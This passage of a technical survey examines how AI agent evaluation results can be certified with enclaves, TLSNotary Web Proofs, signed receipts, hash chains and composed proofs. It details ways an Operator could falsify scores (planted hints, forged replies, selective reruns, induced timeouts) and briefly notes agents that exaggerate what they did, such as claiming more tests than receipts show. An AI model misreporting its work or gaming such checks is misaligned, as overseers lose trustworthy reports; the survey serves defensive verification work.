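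OpenClaw, an open-source agent, took 25 to 38% longer to generate a response with the enclave than without it. Each attestation added 97.8 milliseconds. The machine cost 19 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as a typical ordinary machine that can run OpenClaw, mainly because the enclave keeps its whole operating system in memory. These figures don't include protecting the model, because the agent used GPT-5.1 through an outside service.

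An evaluator could replace the filter with a harness and a grader and keep the rest of the design. But the private agent would need closer control, because the attestation doesn't identify it, and Jin and colleagues warn that an agent able to run arbitrary commands in the enclave might bypass the filter. They suggest loading only text prompts, but that wouldn't stop a coding agent from running commands as part of its task.

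None of these teams built its system to certify evaluations, and none of the designs includes a grader. More generally, *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) finds that several of the hardware building blocks are mature enough for limited use, but that no established framework combines them for a whole agent. It also finds that external tools and services remain outside the protected boundary.

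### Code repositories and terminals

Environments that consist of files and programs are best suited to enclaves, because a container in a confidential virtual machine works much like a container anywhere else. Memory used to be a serious limit for enclaves, and Schnabl and colleagues had to compress their model to fit. Confidential virtual machines have eased this limit for this kind of environment. Starting a new virtual machine for every task is also practical. Bodea and colleagues measured a startup time of about 18 seconds, or two and a half hours for 500 tasks in a row and much less if several run at once.

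The model is often harder to fit inside an enclave than the environment. An H100 usually has 80 gigabytes of memory, and a model at 16-bit precision needs two bytes for each parameter. A model with 40 billion parameters would therefore fill the GPU, leaving no memory for processing text, and one with 400 billion would need at least ten GPUs. Support for confidential computing across several GPUs is only now arriving. According to NVIDIA's *Platform Support*, an early-access release supports confidential containers only on AMD processors and with one GPU each.

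NVIDIA says that its Rubin platform provides the first enclave to span a whole rack. According to VentureBeat, the largest version encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 processors. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72 server* (2026) reported that sales by partners were planned to start in the second half of 2026. The Verifier still has to check dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one system, and NVIDIA's June talk at CC Summit (2026) named this attestation as a challenge. This hardware may remove the limit on model size before such checks become routine. Until then, an Operator with a large model could run only the environment in the enclave, keep the model outside and prove its steps separately.

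### Databases with a simulated user

In tau-bench, an agent serves a simulated customer of a shop or an airline and changes records in a database through a fixed set of tools. The grader compares the final database with the expected one. The database and tools are small, so they would fit in almost any enclave.

The simulated customer is the obstacle, because evaluators often use a commercial model for this role and reach it over the internet. An enclave could show which service it contacted and which prompt it sent, but not which weights produced the reply. To attest the customer fully, the Operator would have to run an open-weight model inside the enclave, where the two models would share GPU memory. A model under test with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 of an H100's 80 gigabytes, which leaves 16 for the second model and the text that both are working on. Alternatively, the customer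 model can run on its own GPU in a second confidential machine.

Replacing the model that plays the customer also changes the test, because the new model may volunteer an order number that the old one gave only when asked. The certified score would then not be comparable with earlier tau-bench results, even for the same agent.

### Desktop virtual machines

OSWorld tests agents that operate a desktop computer and programs such as a browser and an office suite. Each desktop is usually a virtual machine that the harness resets before a task. If the harness runs in a confidential virtual machine, the desktop is a virtual machine inside another one.

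Takiguchi and Kourai (2026) explain in *Nested SEV* that AMD's existing technology offers poor support for running virtual machines inside a protected virtual machine. A Microsoft patch protects the inner machines but leaves the outer one, where the harness would run, exposed to the host. Two other designs, Hecate and OpenHCL, protect both but allow only one inner machine. That might be enough for tests that use one desktop at a time.

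Takiguchi and Kourai's system protects the outer machine and several inner ones, with an average slowdown of 0.9% to 30%, depending on the configuration. In one mode, software in the outer machine can read the inner machines' memory. This suits an evaluation, because the harness and the grader have to inspect the desktop, though it would be a weakness in a cloud with many customers. The system changes the host's virtualisation software, so someone renting a machine can use it only if the cloud provider installs it. Without that support, the Operator could follow AgenTEE's example and run the desktop in a separate confidential machine beside the harness.

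If a desktop image contains licensed software, such as Windows or a commercial design program, the test's author may not be allowed to publish the image, and most Verifiers then can't check its hash. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a possible substitute in which a language model in an enclave inspects the closed code, and the attestation binds the model's verdict to the code's hash. The Verifier no longer needs the code, but has to trust the model's ability to detect problems in it.

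### Live websites

A live website runs on someone else's computers, so the Operator can't put it into an enclave. It must either put a copy there, such as one of WebArena's, or let the agent's requests leave the enclave and authenticate the replies another way, such as with a Web Proof. Copying a site can be difficult, as Omega's two missing sites show. A copied shop also lacks stock, payments and other customers unless the test's author simulates them.

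### The shop test in an enclave

For the shop example, the Operator would run the harness, the repository container and the simulated customer in a confidential virtual machine. A second machine would hold the test script and its expected results. A mirror with the versions available on a chosen date would replace the package registry, and a saved copy would replace the live web page. Before the run, the test's author would publish hashes of all of these.

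This would defeat most of the earlier tricks. If the Operator removed curl from the container or added the script that secretly repairs the delivery fault, the image's hash would change. The Operator couldn't rewrite the customer's reply or have the tool server discard a successful attack, because the attestation covers the code that handles both.

The doctored release notes are harder to exclude, because someone could add them to the mirror before anyone hashes it. The test's author should therefore make the mirror, and the Verifier should compare its packages with the hashes on the public registry. The author also has to decide whether to include the newest version of the library, which fixes the fault. If it is included, the task tests whether the agent thinks of updating; otherwise, the agent has to find the faulty line.

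An Operator that wants a low score can still get one simply by slowing down the enclave until the agent runs out of time, because it controls the physical machine. The timeouts in the trace would then be genuine. Bodea and colleagues assume that an attacker may delay the agents, and they don't defend against denial of service. A limit on the number of steps is safer than a time limit, and it also avoids penalizing honest Operators for the enclave's overhead.

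The Operator could also run the whole attested test twenty times and publish only the best result. Imamura describes the same weakness in attested software audits, where a developer can show only the favourable certificates.

### Proving the environment's steps

Some environments are simple enough to prove without an enclave, with a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which is a proof system for ordinary programs. A developer compiles the program into the instructions of a simple processor. The prover runs it and records the registers and memory accesses at each instruction, then proves that each entry in this record follows from the one before and that each memory read returned the value last written to that address.

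For a customer-service test, the program would be the code of the tools and its data would be the database. One proof would cover one tool call, with the public values

$$\big(H(s_t),\; a_t,\; o_t,\; H(s_{t+1})\big).$$

The proof would show that a database with the first hash, after action $a_t$, returns observation $o_t$ and becomes a database with the second hash. The next proof has to start from the second hash. The model proofs don't establish this about the environment, and proving it requires no trust in the Operator's hardware. The records in the database can stay secret, apart from what the observations reveal.

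The work of proving a run grows with the number of instructions executed. Looking up an order takes few, but a processor that runs a test suite for one minute at three billion instructions per second executes 180 billion. A hypothetical prover that handled one million instructions per second would need 50 hours to prove that minute. Proving a browser or a full desktop is even less practical. The proof can also include an outside reply only as an input, which brings back the problem of source integrity.

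Some graders are also unsuitable. A fixed list of tests is an ordinary program, but according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, properties such as the absence of known vulnerabilities are too open-ended to write easily as a circuit. A Verifier might want to check the shop for known vulnerabilities, because a repair that corrects the delivery price can also introduce one.

### Replaying the run

If the environment contains no secrets, the Verifier may not need a proof of it and can rerun it instead. A program that starts from the same state and receives the same inputs at the same points behaves the same way each time. The Operator therefore records everything that could differ between two runs, including network replies, clock readings, random numbers and the scheduling order of parallel tasks. Anyone with the starting files and this record can repeat the run and compare the observations.

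The model doesn't have to be open, because the Verifier can take its actions from the trace and rely on separate proofs that the model produced them. The Verifier replays the environment to check its responses to those actions.

*FDE-Bench* uses a limited form of replay for grading. When the agent finishes, the harness keeps only the files that the task specifies in advance and shuts down the live environment. It then applies those files to a clean copy and runs hidden checks there. An agent gets no credit for a service that it started by hand but didn't write into its configuration. In the shop example, the same procedure would remove any benefit from a helpful script that had changed files outside the agent's patch.

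*FDE-Bench* lists task scheduling and network timing as sources of variation that remain even when software versions are fixed. A full recording would have to capture both, which takes special software and slows the run. Replay also can't expose a false input. If the Operator forged the registry's reply before recording it, every Verifier would replay the forgery and get matching results. Replay therefore works best for environments that need nothing from outside. It also requires the test's author to release the environment, and future models may then train on it.

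### Does a closed environment still resemble real use?

The main objection to all these methods is that an environment closed enough to certify may no longer resemble the one where customers use the agent. The real registry receives new packages every day and sometimes fails, real web pages change and may contain hostile text, and real customers lose patience. An agent that does well in the closed environment could therefore do badly in real use.

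In *AI Sandboxes*, Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) describe a hypothetical robot controller that passes a large set of simulated tests, then makes unsafe contact with a real object because the simulation idealised the gripper and the timing. They propose that a claim about deployment should be no stronger than the weakest evidence it needs. By that rule, an attestation does not strengthen the claim if its weakest part is the realism of the test.

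Many existing tests, though, are artificial even without an enclave. Most coding benchmarks already use fixed containers, and tau-bench uses an invented shop. Moving the same files into an enclave makes the test no less realistic, and the Verifier no longer has to take the Operator's word for what happened. The objection is stronger when the Operator replaces live parts to make attestation possible, as with the shop's registry and web page. The Operator can then run the live version as well and publish both scores. If the agent repairs 42% of the faults in the closed version and 70% in the uncertified live one, the Verifier can ask the Operator to explain the higher live score.

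Tests for dangerous abilities require more caution, because a certified low score is weaker evidence of safety than a certified high score is of danger. An agent that breaks into a computer in a closed environment has shown that it can do so under those conditions, but an agent that fails may have failed because the environment lacked a tool or web page that a real attacker would have had.

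## How can answers from websites and outside services be authenticated?

An agent that uses the live package registry and the live documentation page sends requests to other organisations' computers, so the Verifier needs evidence that the replies in the trace came from those computers. Most websites encrypt their traffic with TLS, the protocol behind "https" addresses, but a saved TLS session doesn't prove to anyone outside it where the replies came from.

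At the start of a TLS session, the server identifies itself with a certificate and the two sides agree on secret keys. Every later message carries a message authentication code, a checksum that only someone with the key can compute. But the client and the server hold the same key, so the client can change a reply afterwards and compute a new checksum for it. TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains this weakness and adds that TLS gives the server no way to sign the data. In an evaluation, the client is the harness, which the Operator runs. The Operator could save a genuine session with the registry, add four helpful lines to the release notes, and produce a transcript that passes every check.

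To prevent this, a notary can hold part of the key, or an enclave can hold all of it, so that the Operator doesn't control it alone. Alternatively, the server can sign its replies with a separate key that the client never has.

### A notary holds part of the key

TLSNotary is an open-source protocol that a research lab of the Ethereum Foundation develops. It produces a Web Proof in these steps.

1. The Operator and the notary agree on how much data the session may carry and prepare cryptographic material for that amount.
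2. They carry out the TLS handshake together by multi-party computation, which lets two parties compute a result without showing each other their secret inputs. Each ends up with a share of the session keys. The server sees an ordinary connection.
3. They encrypt the request jointly and the Operator sends it. The Operator stores the encrypted reply and commits to it, but can't read it yet.
4. After the connection closes, the notary gives its key share to the Operator, who decrypts the reply. The Operator now has the whole key, but it is too late to forge anything, because the commitment already fixes the encrypted reply and its checksum.
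5. The notary signs a commitment to the transcript and the server's identity. It has learned the time and length of the messages, but not their content or which server sent them.
6. Later, the Operator discloses parts of the transcript. The Verifier checks them against the notary's signature and checks the server's certificate.

An agent's trace contains tool calls and observations, whereas a Web Proof contains web requests and replies. Grigor and colleagues connect the two with two fixed functions. One turns a tool call into a request, and the other extracts the observation from the reply. The agent's published description includes the hashes of both functions. Without this check, the Operator could ask the registry about a different library and present the genuine reply as the answer to the agent's tool call.

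The Operator may hide parts of the transcript to protect passwords and access keys. But in an evaluation, hiding one line of the registry's reply could conceal the version that fixes the fault, so the Verifier should accept hidden parts only in the request. Revealing the whole reply also makes it less work to prove. According to TLSNotary (2026), that work drops to a constant amount if the Operator reveals everything in the reply, but returns to the full amount if even one byte is hidden.

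The proof convinces an outsider only if the outsider trusts the notary. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) states that a notary and a client could invent a whole session together, and that no mathematics can rule this out for someone who wasn't present. An auditor can solve this problem by acting as the notary, but then has to be online whenever the agent opens a page. The Verifier can also demand signatures from several independent notaries, but each notary needs its own session, so the Operator would have to repeat the request, and a live page might change between requests. Grigor and colleagues suggest avoiding the repetition by splitting a single notary's role among several parties, but TLSNotary considers this not yet practical.

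### Size, speed and protocol version

Grigor and colleagues measured Web Proofs on calls to hosted language models, with requests of 500 bytes and replies of one kilobyte. A model's provider doesn't store the conversation between calls, so the agent resends all of it each time and the requests grow. The researchers first tried a single session for the whole conversation, but it took 9.8 seconds to set up and ran out of capacity after six messages. They then opened a new, larger session for each message and prepared it while the previous call was still running. This cut the setup to 1.5 seconds and allowed the conversation to reach 32 rounds.

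| Model | Direct call | Enclave proxy | Web Proof, round 1 | Web Proof, round 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s | 3.30 s | 7.30 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s | 2.46 s | 6.61 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s | 5.34 s | 8.86 s |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s | 1.33 s | 5.94 s |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.06 s | 1.59 s | 6.03 s |

In the first round, a call through Web Proofs takes 1.16 to 1.77 times as long as a direct call, depending on the model. By round 32 the factor is 1.93 to 7.89, and it is above three for four of the five models. Grigor and colleagues describe the overhead as typically below three times a direct call, which is true of the first round but not of round 32. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Web Proofs, because the direct call is always a short first message, and a long conversation would slow direct calls too.

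The conversations in this experiment were also short for an agent. At 1.5 kilobytes per round, the request in round 32 is about 47 kilobytes long. The researchers' own notaries accepted up to 64 kilobytes in each direction, and a public notary accepted only 4 kilobytes sent and 16 received. A coding agent that reads a few source files would soon exceed either limit. Grigor and colleagues propose summarising older parts of the conversation to keep requests short, but in an evaluation this would change what the model reads and possibly its score.

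The current software has no fixed maximum for the data in a session. TLSNotary's *Configuration* explains that both sides set limits before each session and that the session aborts if either direction exceeds its limit. Outgoing data adds a lot of overhead because the two parties have to encrypt it jointly while the server waits. Incoming data adds almost none if the Operator decrypts it after the connection closes. TLSNotary expected that, after an upgrade planned for 2025, the client would upload 39 megabytes for a one-kilobyte request with a 100-kilobyte reply. By the formula behind that estimate, a 47-kilobyte request to a model would require an upload of almost 500 megabytes. Web Proofs therefore suit an agent that reads web pages much better than one that sends a long history to a hosted model.

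TLSNotary is also limited to an older version of the TLS protocol. Its *Introduction* lists TLS 1.2 as supported and TLS 1.3 as planned, but the lab's roadmap, PSE's *TLSNotary*, marks the TLS 1.3 work as paused. According to TLSNotary, support for TLS 1.2 is still almost universal, but a test can't notarize a site that accepts only TLS 1.3. The software is also unfinished. TLSNotary has announced a first beta, and PSE plans a production release for the second half of 2026.

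TLSNotary's faster *Proxy Mode* drops the multi-party computation. The notary forwards the encrypted traffic between the client and the server, then checks a zero-knowledge proof that ties this traffic to a legitimate session. The client holds the complete keys, so the proof is sound only if the Operator can't insert its own traffic into the connection between the notary and the server. An auditor who runs the notary in a separate data centre could reasonably accept that assumption, but the Operator's own network would be a poor place for the notary.

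### An enclave holds the whole key

In the design that Grigor and colleagues trace to an earlier system, Town Crier, a program in an enclave acts as the client. It opens the TLS session, checks the server's certificate, sends the request, and attests to the exchange. The keys never leave the enclave, so the Operator can't use them to forge a reply. The website doesn't have to change anything.

An enclave proxy is much faster than a Web Proof. In the table above, it added at most 18% to the time of a direct call. The payment service Peer moved from Web Proofs to an AWS Nitro enclave for this reason, and reported that verification time fell from about thirty seconds to under one. TLSNotary's *Where does your trust live?* (2026) describes the move and argues against it because users' privacy now depends on a chip and its vendor instead of on cryptography.

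Privacy is also why Grigor and colleagues don't use an enclave for everything. The proxy reads each message in plain text, and a side-channel attack might extract that text even if the attacker can't change it. With a Web Proof, the notary never has the plain text. The researchers compared the available methods for an agent that calls outside services.

| Method | Estimated running time, direct call = 1 | Whom or what the Verifier trusts | Main restriction |
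|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave proxy | About 1 | Hardware vendor, enclave, server | The enclave reads the messages |
| Tool or model run in an enclave | 1 to 1.3 | Hardware vendor, enclave | The service has to run there |
| Web Proof | 2 to 5 | Notary, server | Long requests are slow |
| Re-running by a committee | One run per member | Honest majority | Needs repeatable results |
| Cryptographic proof | 100 to 10,000 | Cryptography | Suits small computations |

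These are rough estimates from December 2025. The last row predates FlashProve and Sable, whose overheads fall below the range. The committee method works badly for live websites because two members who open the same page a second apart may receive different text.

Grigor and colleagues combined two of these methods in VeriTrade, an agent that manages a portfolio. It fetches prices from CoinGecko and market sentiment from Polymarket through an enclave proxy, since both are public. It then asks Claude Haiku 4.5 for a decision through a Web Proof, which keeps the access key and the prompt secret, and trades on a decentralised exchange. Each decision comes with proofs that anyone can check. An authenticated decision took 5.8 seconds on average with the Web Proof, compared with 4.2 seconds when the model call also went through the enclave proxy. The difference hardly matters for an agent that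 trades periodically. But an evaluation with 500 tasks and 40 model calls per task would take about nine hours longer with Web Proofs if the calls ran one after another.

The proxy's location matters more in an evaluation than in trading. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that TEE.fail, a physical attack on enclaves, costs $1,000 and takes 15 minutes, and concludes that only the data centre's physical security protects the attestation keys. An Operator who owns the machine already has physical access, and could use the extracted keys to sign attestations for sessions that never took place. The proxy should therefore run on a machine owned by a cloud provider or an auditor. A notary can also run inside an enclave, which makes collusion harder, and the notary still can't read the messages. Grigor and colleagues measured a slowdown of only 12% over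 32 rounds.

### The service signs a receipt

In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's request should sign a record of it. Under this protocol, called Sello, the agent presents an access token containing its owner's public encryption key. The service checks the token, carries out or refuses the request, and writes a receipt with the time, the type of action, the outcome, and hashes of the input and output. It encrypts the receipt for the owner, signs it with its own key, and submits it to a public transparency log. The owner later uses a hash of the token to find the receipts in the log, checks the signatures, and decrypts the contents.

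A Verifier could use such receipts to check a published trace by hashing each observation and comparing the result with the output hash. Nobody would have to trust a notary or an enclave. On a laptop, the service took 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and the owner took 0.28 milliseconds to check it, not counting the time to reach the log. Each receipt is less than half a kilobyte, however long the reply is.

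Figuera wants to protect the owner from whoever runs the agent. In an evaluation these two are usually the same party, so an auditor would have to issue the token and put its own encryption key in it. The signature must also come from a service independent of the Operator. In several existing systems Figuera reviews, the agent's own platform or a gateway the Operator controls signs the receipts, and such a signature is no evidence against the Operator. The same is true of a signature from a tool server that the Operator runs for the test, even if the server follows Sello exactly.

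Receipts require services to cooperate, but services have little reason to. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. A package registry might eventually sign its replies, since its users already worry about tampered software, but it's hard to see why the author of a documentation page would. For now, receipts are realistic mainly for services that an auditor or a test's author sets up for the evaluation.

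### What the server's identity leaves open

All three methods support roughly the same claim, that the server at this address sent these bytes in this session. A receipt relies on the service's own signature, and the other two rely on the server's certificate. None of them shows that the content is true. If the documentation page gives the wrong formula for delivery prices, a Web Proof of the page shows only that the server sent that formula.

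They also don't show who controls the content. The Operator could register an innocent-looking address, publish the solution there, and let the agent find it. The certificate would be valid, because it shows only that the server belongs to that address. The test's author can prevent this by fixing a list of permitted addresses in advance. The list doesn't help when outsiders can edit a permitted site, though, and many documentation pages accept corrections from the public. A week before the test, the Operator could submit a harmless correction that includes the four lines the agent needs.

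A proof also doesn't show what another visitor would have seen. Websites often vary their content by location, login, browser or earlier visits, and an Operator with influence over a site could show the hint only to its own agent. An auditor can check for this by opening the same page from another network at about the same time. Special treatment is unlikely if the two copies match, but a difference may be harmless, such as a changed advertisement or a local price.

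Another weakness, which Grigor and colleagues acknowledge, is that their system can't stop someone from reusing an old proof. In the shop example, the Operator could notarize the registry's list of versions before the library's maintainers release the fix, then present that list a month later. The list would be genuine but out of date. Grigor and colleagues suggest adding timestamps or public random numbers that nobody could have known earlier. The Verifier would also need a rule for how old a reply may be.

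A missing reply leaves nothing to authenticate, so someone could still falsely report a timeout. Web Proofs may also cause real timeouts. TLSNotary warns that a server may time out on a large reply if the two parties decrypt it jointly during the session. An evaluator should therefore record how often requests fail with and without notarization, so that the agent doesn't lose points for failures that notarization caused.

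### Hosted models and API routers

Many agents reach their model over the internet through a provider's API. A Web Proof of such a call shows that the provider's server sent the reply, but not which weights produced it. The sample description of VeriTrade in Grigor and colleagues' paper gives the model as "gpt-4o-2024-05-13" and the address as OpenAI's. A certificate can confirm the address, but the provider chooses the model's name and could serve different weights under the same name without invalidating any proof.

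How much this matters depends on who the Operator is. A university that tests a company's model could invent or alter replies, and a Web Proof prevents that. But when a developer tests its own model, it also owns the server, so the Web Proof establishes only that the reply came from the developer's own server, which was not in doubt. The developer could still answer the test with a larger model than the one it sells, which is the substitution the weights hash was meant to expose.

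A provider's reply can be linked to a hash of the model's weights only if the provider attests its own inference. The provider could run the model in an enclave and attach an attestation to each reply, or attach a proof such as FlashProve's. Either would require changes to its serving system, whereas Web Proofs are appealing because they require nothing from the provider.

A simulated customer's replies are easier to authenticate. If the Operator reaches the customer model through another company's API, a Web Proof shows that the Operator didn't rewrite the replies. The proof also has to disclose the prompt, because otherwise the Operator could tell the customer model to reveal the cause of the fault. The Verifier still doesn't know the model's weights, but no longer has to trust the Operator's copy of the dialogue.

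Some agents reach providers through an API router, a service that offers many providers' models at one address. The router ends the agent's TLS session and opens a new one to the provider, so it can read and change everything that passes between them. For instance, it could replace a package name in an installation command with the name of a malicious package. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Aegis, a system that moves the part of the router handling this traffic into an enclave. Aegis passes requests and replies on byte for byte, and it can send them only to addresses in its attested image. Accounts and billing stay outside the enclave. Before the agent's computer sends any text, it checks the enclave's attestation against the hash of code that the user has inspected.

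The relay has 851 lines of code, short enough for a person or a coding agent to review. To test this, Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in it. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. The relay added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, 2 of them from the enclave and its checks. Relaying the bytes unchanged makes the attestation easier to interpret. If attested code rewrites messages, the attestation shows that this code ran, but not that the provider received the user's exact request.

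Xie and colleagues assume the provider is honest and identify it by its address and certificate, as a Web Proof does, so Aegis doesn't supply the missing link to the weights. Aegis protects a router's user from the router's operator, but in an evaluation the user is the Operator, and it is the Verifier who needs protection from the Operator. The assurance also lasts only for the live session, leaving no signed record for a Verifier to check later. Xie and colleagues note that a deployment could add receipts tied to fresh random numbers. If it did, and the enclave ran on hardware that isn't the Operator's, Aegis could serve as an enclave proxy for model calls.

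### The registry and the live page

For the shop test, the Verifier can authenticate package files by comparing their hashes with the public registry, as it did for the mirror, because the files normally don't change after publication. Web Proofs are needed only for the parts that do change, mainly the list of available versions and the release notes. The requests for these are short and the replies contain no secrets, so an Operator could notarize them with little overhead and disclose the replies in full. The doctored release notes would then fail the check, as would a list missing the newest version, unless the Operator reused an old proof.

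TLSNotary recommends a simpler proxy for public data, because there is no benefit in hiding those messages from the notary. A harness that already runs in an enclave can serve as the proxy. It only needs to keep the TLS keys inside the enclave and include the trusted root certificates in its attested image.

If the documentation page looks different on the day of the audit, the Verifier can also tell from an authenticated copy that the text changed on the server and that the Operator didn't edit the trace. The trace alone couldn't show this. The Verifier can then check the page's revision history, if there is one, to see who changed the page shortly before the test. If the maintainers keep no history, an auditor's copy from the week before would serve the same purpose.

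## Can the steps of a run be joined into one complete record?

An Operator who follows all this advice ends up with many separate certificates. In the shop test, these may include an attestation for each command in the container, a Web Proof for each page from the registry and a proof for each model step. Each certificate covers one exchange, but a score describes a whole run, so the Verifier has to check that the exchanges belong together and that none is missing.

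### How VET combines proofs

Grigor and colleagues built VET, the framework behind their trading agent, to join such pieces. They describe each part of an agent by a relation, the set of input and output pairs that the part would honestly produce. There is one relation for the model, which they call the core, and one for each tool $t$:

$$R_{\text{Core}} = \{(h, (y, T)) : (y, T) = \text{Core}(h)\}, \qquad R_t = \{(x, r) : r = \text{tool}_t(x)\}.$$

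Here $h$ is the transcript so far, $y$ is the text the model outputs, $T$ is the set of tool calls it requests, $x$ is the input to a tool and $r$ is the tool's reply. Each relation has its own proof system. A proof for one step shows that the step's input and output satisfy the right relation.

The Verifier checks all these proofs, then rebuilds the transcript from them and checks that it is consistent. The tool call in the model's output must match the call the tool answered, and the tool's reply must appear unchanged in the model's next input. Without this check, an Operator could combine a genuine model step from one run with a genuine registry reply from another.

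The check compares only texts, because VET treats tools as functions without memory. For the shop's repository, the Verifier would also have to confirm that each command started from the files the previous command left behind. If the harness shortens a long transcript, for example by replacing the first 50 steps with a summary, the Operator has to prove how the summary was produced. Otherwise, the Operator could add a hint to it.

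Every proof system withstands some adversaries and not others. VET's composition theorem states that the combined proof is sound against the class

$$\text{Adv}_A = \text{Adv}_{\text{Core}} \cap \bigcap_{t} \text{Adv}_t,$$

which contains only the adversaries that every part withstands. The argument is by contradiction. If the Verifier accepts a false output although the transcript is consistent, at least one of the partial proofs must be a forgery, and that contradicts the soundness of its proof system. The probabilities of forgery add up at worst. With 120 steps and a one-in-a-billion chance of forging each proof, the total is at most 120 in a billion.

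Suppose the Operator proves the model steps cryptographically, runs the container in an enclave and notarises the registry's replies. A Verifier who accepts the combined result has to accept the trust assumptions of all three mechanisms. The model proofs still hold if the Operator colludes with the notary or has extracted the enclave's keys, but the combined proof fails in either case. These assumptions can't be treated as small error probabilities and added up, because a notary that chooses to be dishonest can falsify every transcript it signs.

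### Why 92% coverage isn't 92% assurance

In a run of 120 steps, an enclave might attest 70, a notary might co-sign 40, and 10 might have no signature because the simulated customer ran on the Operator's own server. The Operator could truthfully advertise that 92% of the steps are verified, but a customer could not infer from this that the result is 92% certain, or even mostly certain.

In VET's terms, an unsigned step has a proof system that accepts anything. It withstands no dishonest Operator, so the intersection contains none either, and the theorem guarantees nothing about the run. The Operator knows which ten steps are unsigned and can put the forgery there, so the percentage of signed steps is less informative than it would be if errors fell on random steps. For example, the Operator could forge a customer message at step 15 saying that the overcharge happened only with two parcels.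 The agent's remaining 105 steps may then all be genuine responses to a forged hint.

In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) states a similar theorem for chains of agents that pass work to one another. If nobody can verify the behaviour of one agent inside the chain, end-to-end verification fails for every agent after it.

Coverage still tells the Verifier where to look. If the unsigned steps were commands in a published container, the Verifier could repeat them. If they were a customer's replies, it could at least work out how much the gaps matter across the whole test. Suppose the agent attempts 100 tasks, with these results:

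| | Every step has evidence | Some steps have none |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 60 | 10 |
| Failed | 18 | 12 |

A hint may have caused any of the 10 passes on the right, and a false error message may have caused any of the 12 failures. Without interference, the agent would have scored between 60% and 82%. If an Operator publishes only the 70% score, readers won't know about this uncertainty.

### Tying the evidence to one run

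VET accepts an output $m$ as authentic if some valid trace $\tau$ contains it. That suits a trading agent, whose users want to know whether it decided on a particular trade. A score has to refer to one designated run that someone chose before knowing its outcome. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so repeated runs can end differently. An agent that repairs a fault in 1% of attempts has a 95% chance of repairing it at least once in 300. The successful trace would be valid, but it would be weak evidence of how the agent normally performs.

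An auditor can designate a run by issuing a session identifier that names the task and the attempt. Every attestation, model proof and notarised request then has to include the identifier, so pieces from different runs can't be combined into one record. A website won't repeat the identifier in its reply, but the Operator could put it in a part of the request that the site ignores, and the Web Proof would cover it.

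The auditor also supplies a nonce, a random number that it reveals only when the run starts. Evidence that contains the nonce can't be older than that moment. When the run ends, an outside service signs the hash of the finished record together with the current time, which shows that the record existed by then. The run must therefore fit in the window between the nonce's release and the time stamp. If a run takes 40 minutes and the window is an hour long, the Operator can't repeat it and choose the better result.

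The Operator could still start twenty copies at once with the same identifier and nonce. The auditor can make this harder by requiring the hash of each new entry within seconds of the step. The Operator then has to commit to one copy's early steps before it knows how that copy will end. The Verifier still has to assume that the Operator publishes all its designated runs, not just the favourable ones.

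### One proof for the whole sequence

The Verifier of a 120-step run may not want to check 120 separate proofs. *Binding Agent ID*, a design from December 2025, folds them into one. It uses a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which can also prove that a program checked another proof. Each turn's proof covers three things:

1. The proof of the previous turn is valid, so nobody can extend a broken chain or change the order of turns.
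2. An outside reply, such as the model's, came from a named server over an encrypted web session.
3. The agent's registered program read the requested action, called the tool and updated the record correctly.

The last proof therefore covers the whole sequence of turns, along with a check of the agent's configuration and the owner's face at the start. The model runs on a provider's server, so the proof doesn't identify its weights.

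Outside data is the weakest part of the design. The virtual machine checks the server's certificate, the derivation of the session key, the decryption of the reply and the hash of the result. The Operator could still pass these checks with a reply it had encrypted itself, so the design also needs a notary or another party to hold part of the key.

*Binding Agent ID* reports a complete prototype, with identity contracts for the Ethereum blockchain and circuits for the virtual machine, and says verification takes milliseconds. Registering an agent used about 508,000 gas, Ethereum's unit of computation, and updating one used about 129,000. The gas figures cover only the identity register, so they don't show how long it takes to prove an agent's turn.

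Zhou criticises using a program's hash as the agent's identity. If an agent finds a new tool while it runs, its program stays the same, so its proofs remain valid. In the shop test, the new tool might supply the repair. Zhou proposes a certificate with a hash of the agent's complete list of tools, including their versions, code hashes and permissions. Any change to the list would then block the agent's access until someone authorises it again. But for closed-source tools, the hash covers only the public description, so the owner could change what the tool does without changing the hash.

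### Hash chains, receipts and the signing key

Most records use something much cheaper than a recursive proof. In a hash chain, each link $\ell_j$ combines the new entry $e_j$ with the link before it:

$$\ell_j = H(e_j \,\|\, \ell_{j-1}).$$

If someone changes, deletes or moves entry 50, every link from there on changes, and the last link no longer matches the one signed when the run ended.

The value of the chain depends on who signs the last link. An Operator who holds the signing key can rewrite entry 50, recompute the later links and sign the new last link. If an auditor holds the key, the Operator can't change the record after the auditor has signed it. The Operator may still be able to cut the record short, for instance just after the agent's repair passes a test and before a careless edit breaks it again. The auditor should therefore sign a closing entry only when the run has reached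 the end set by the test's rules.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (March 2026) describes a way to sign individual tool calls. The agent's runtime, the software that executes the tools, writes a receipt for each call with the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the input and output, then adds a checksum computed with a secret key. The model doesn't have the key, so it can't forge a receipt for a call that never took place.

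The runtime then compares the model's claims with the receipts. If the agent reports that it tested the shop on 20 orders and the receipt shows 3, the runtime can flag the claim. On a benchmark of 1,800 constructed responses, the system detected 91% of the errors the benchmark's author had inserted and raised false alarms on 4% of the correct responses. It added about 12 milliseconds to each response. Real errors may be subtler than the inserted ones. The method can't produce receipts for the internal calls of another autonomous agent that the runtime doesn't control. For such an agent, the system instead opened the web addresses it cited and caught 78.4% of the invented addresses.

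These receipts could help an honest evaluator grade an agent that exaggerates. They offer much less protection against the Operator, who runs the runtime and has its key. As with a saved TLS session, anyone able to check a receipt could also have forged it, because the same key is used to make and check receipts. An ordinary digital signature would fix that, but the Operator could still sign false receipts. Figuera's receipts avoid this second problem if a service independent of the Operator signs them.

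### Events that never became entries

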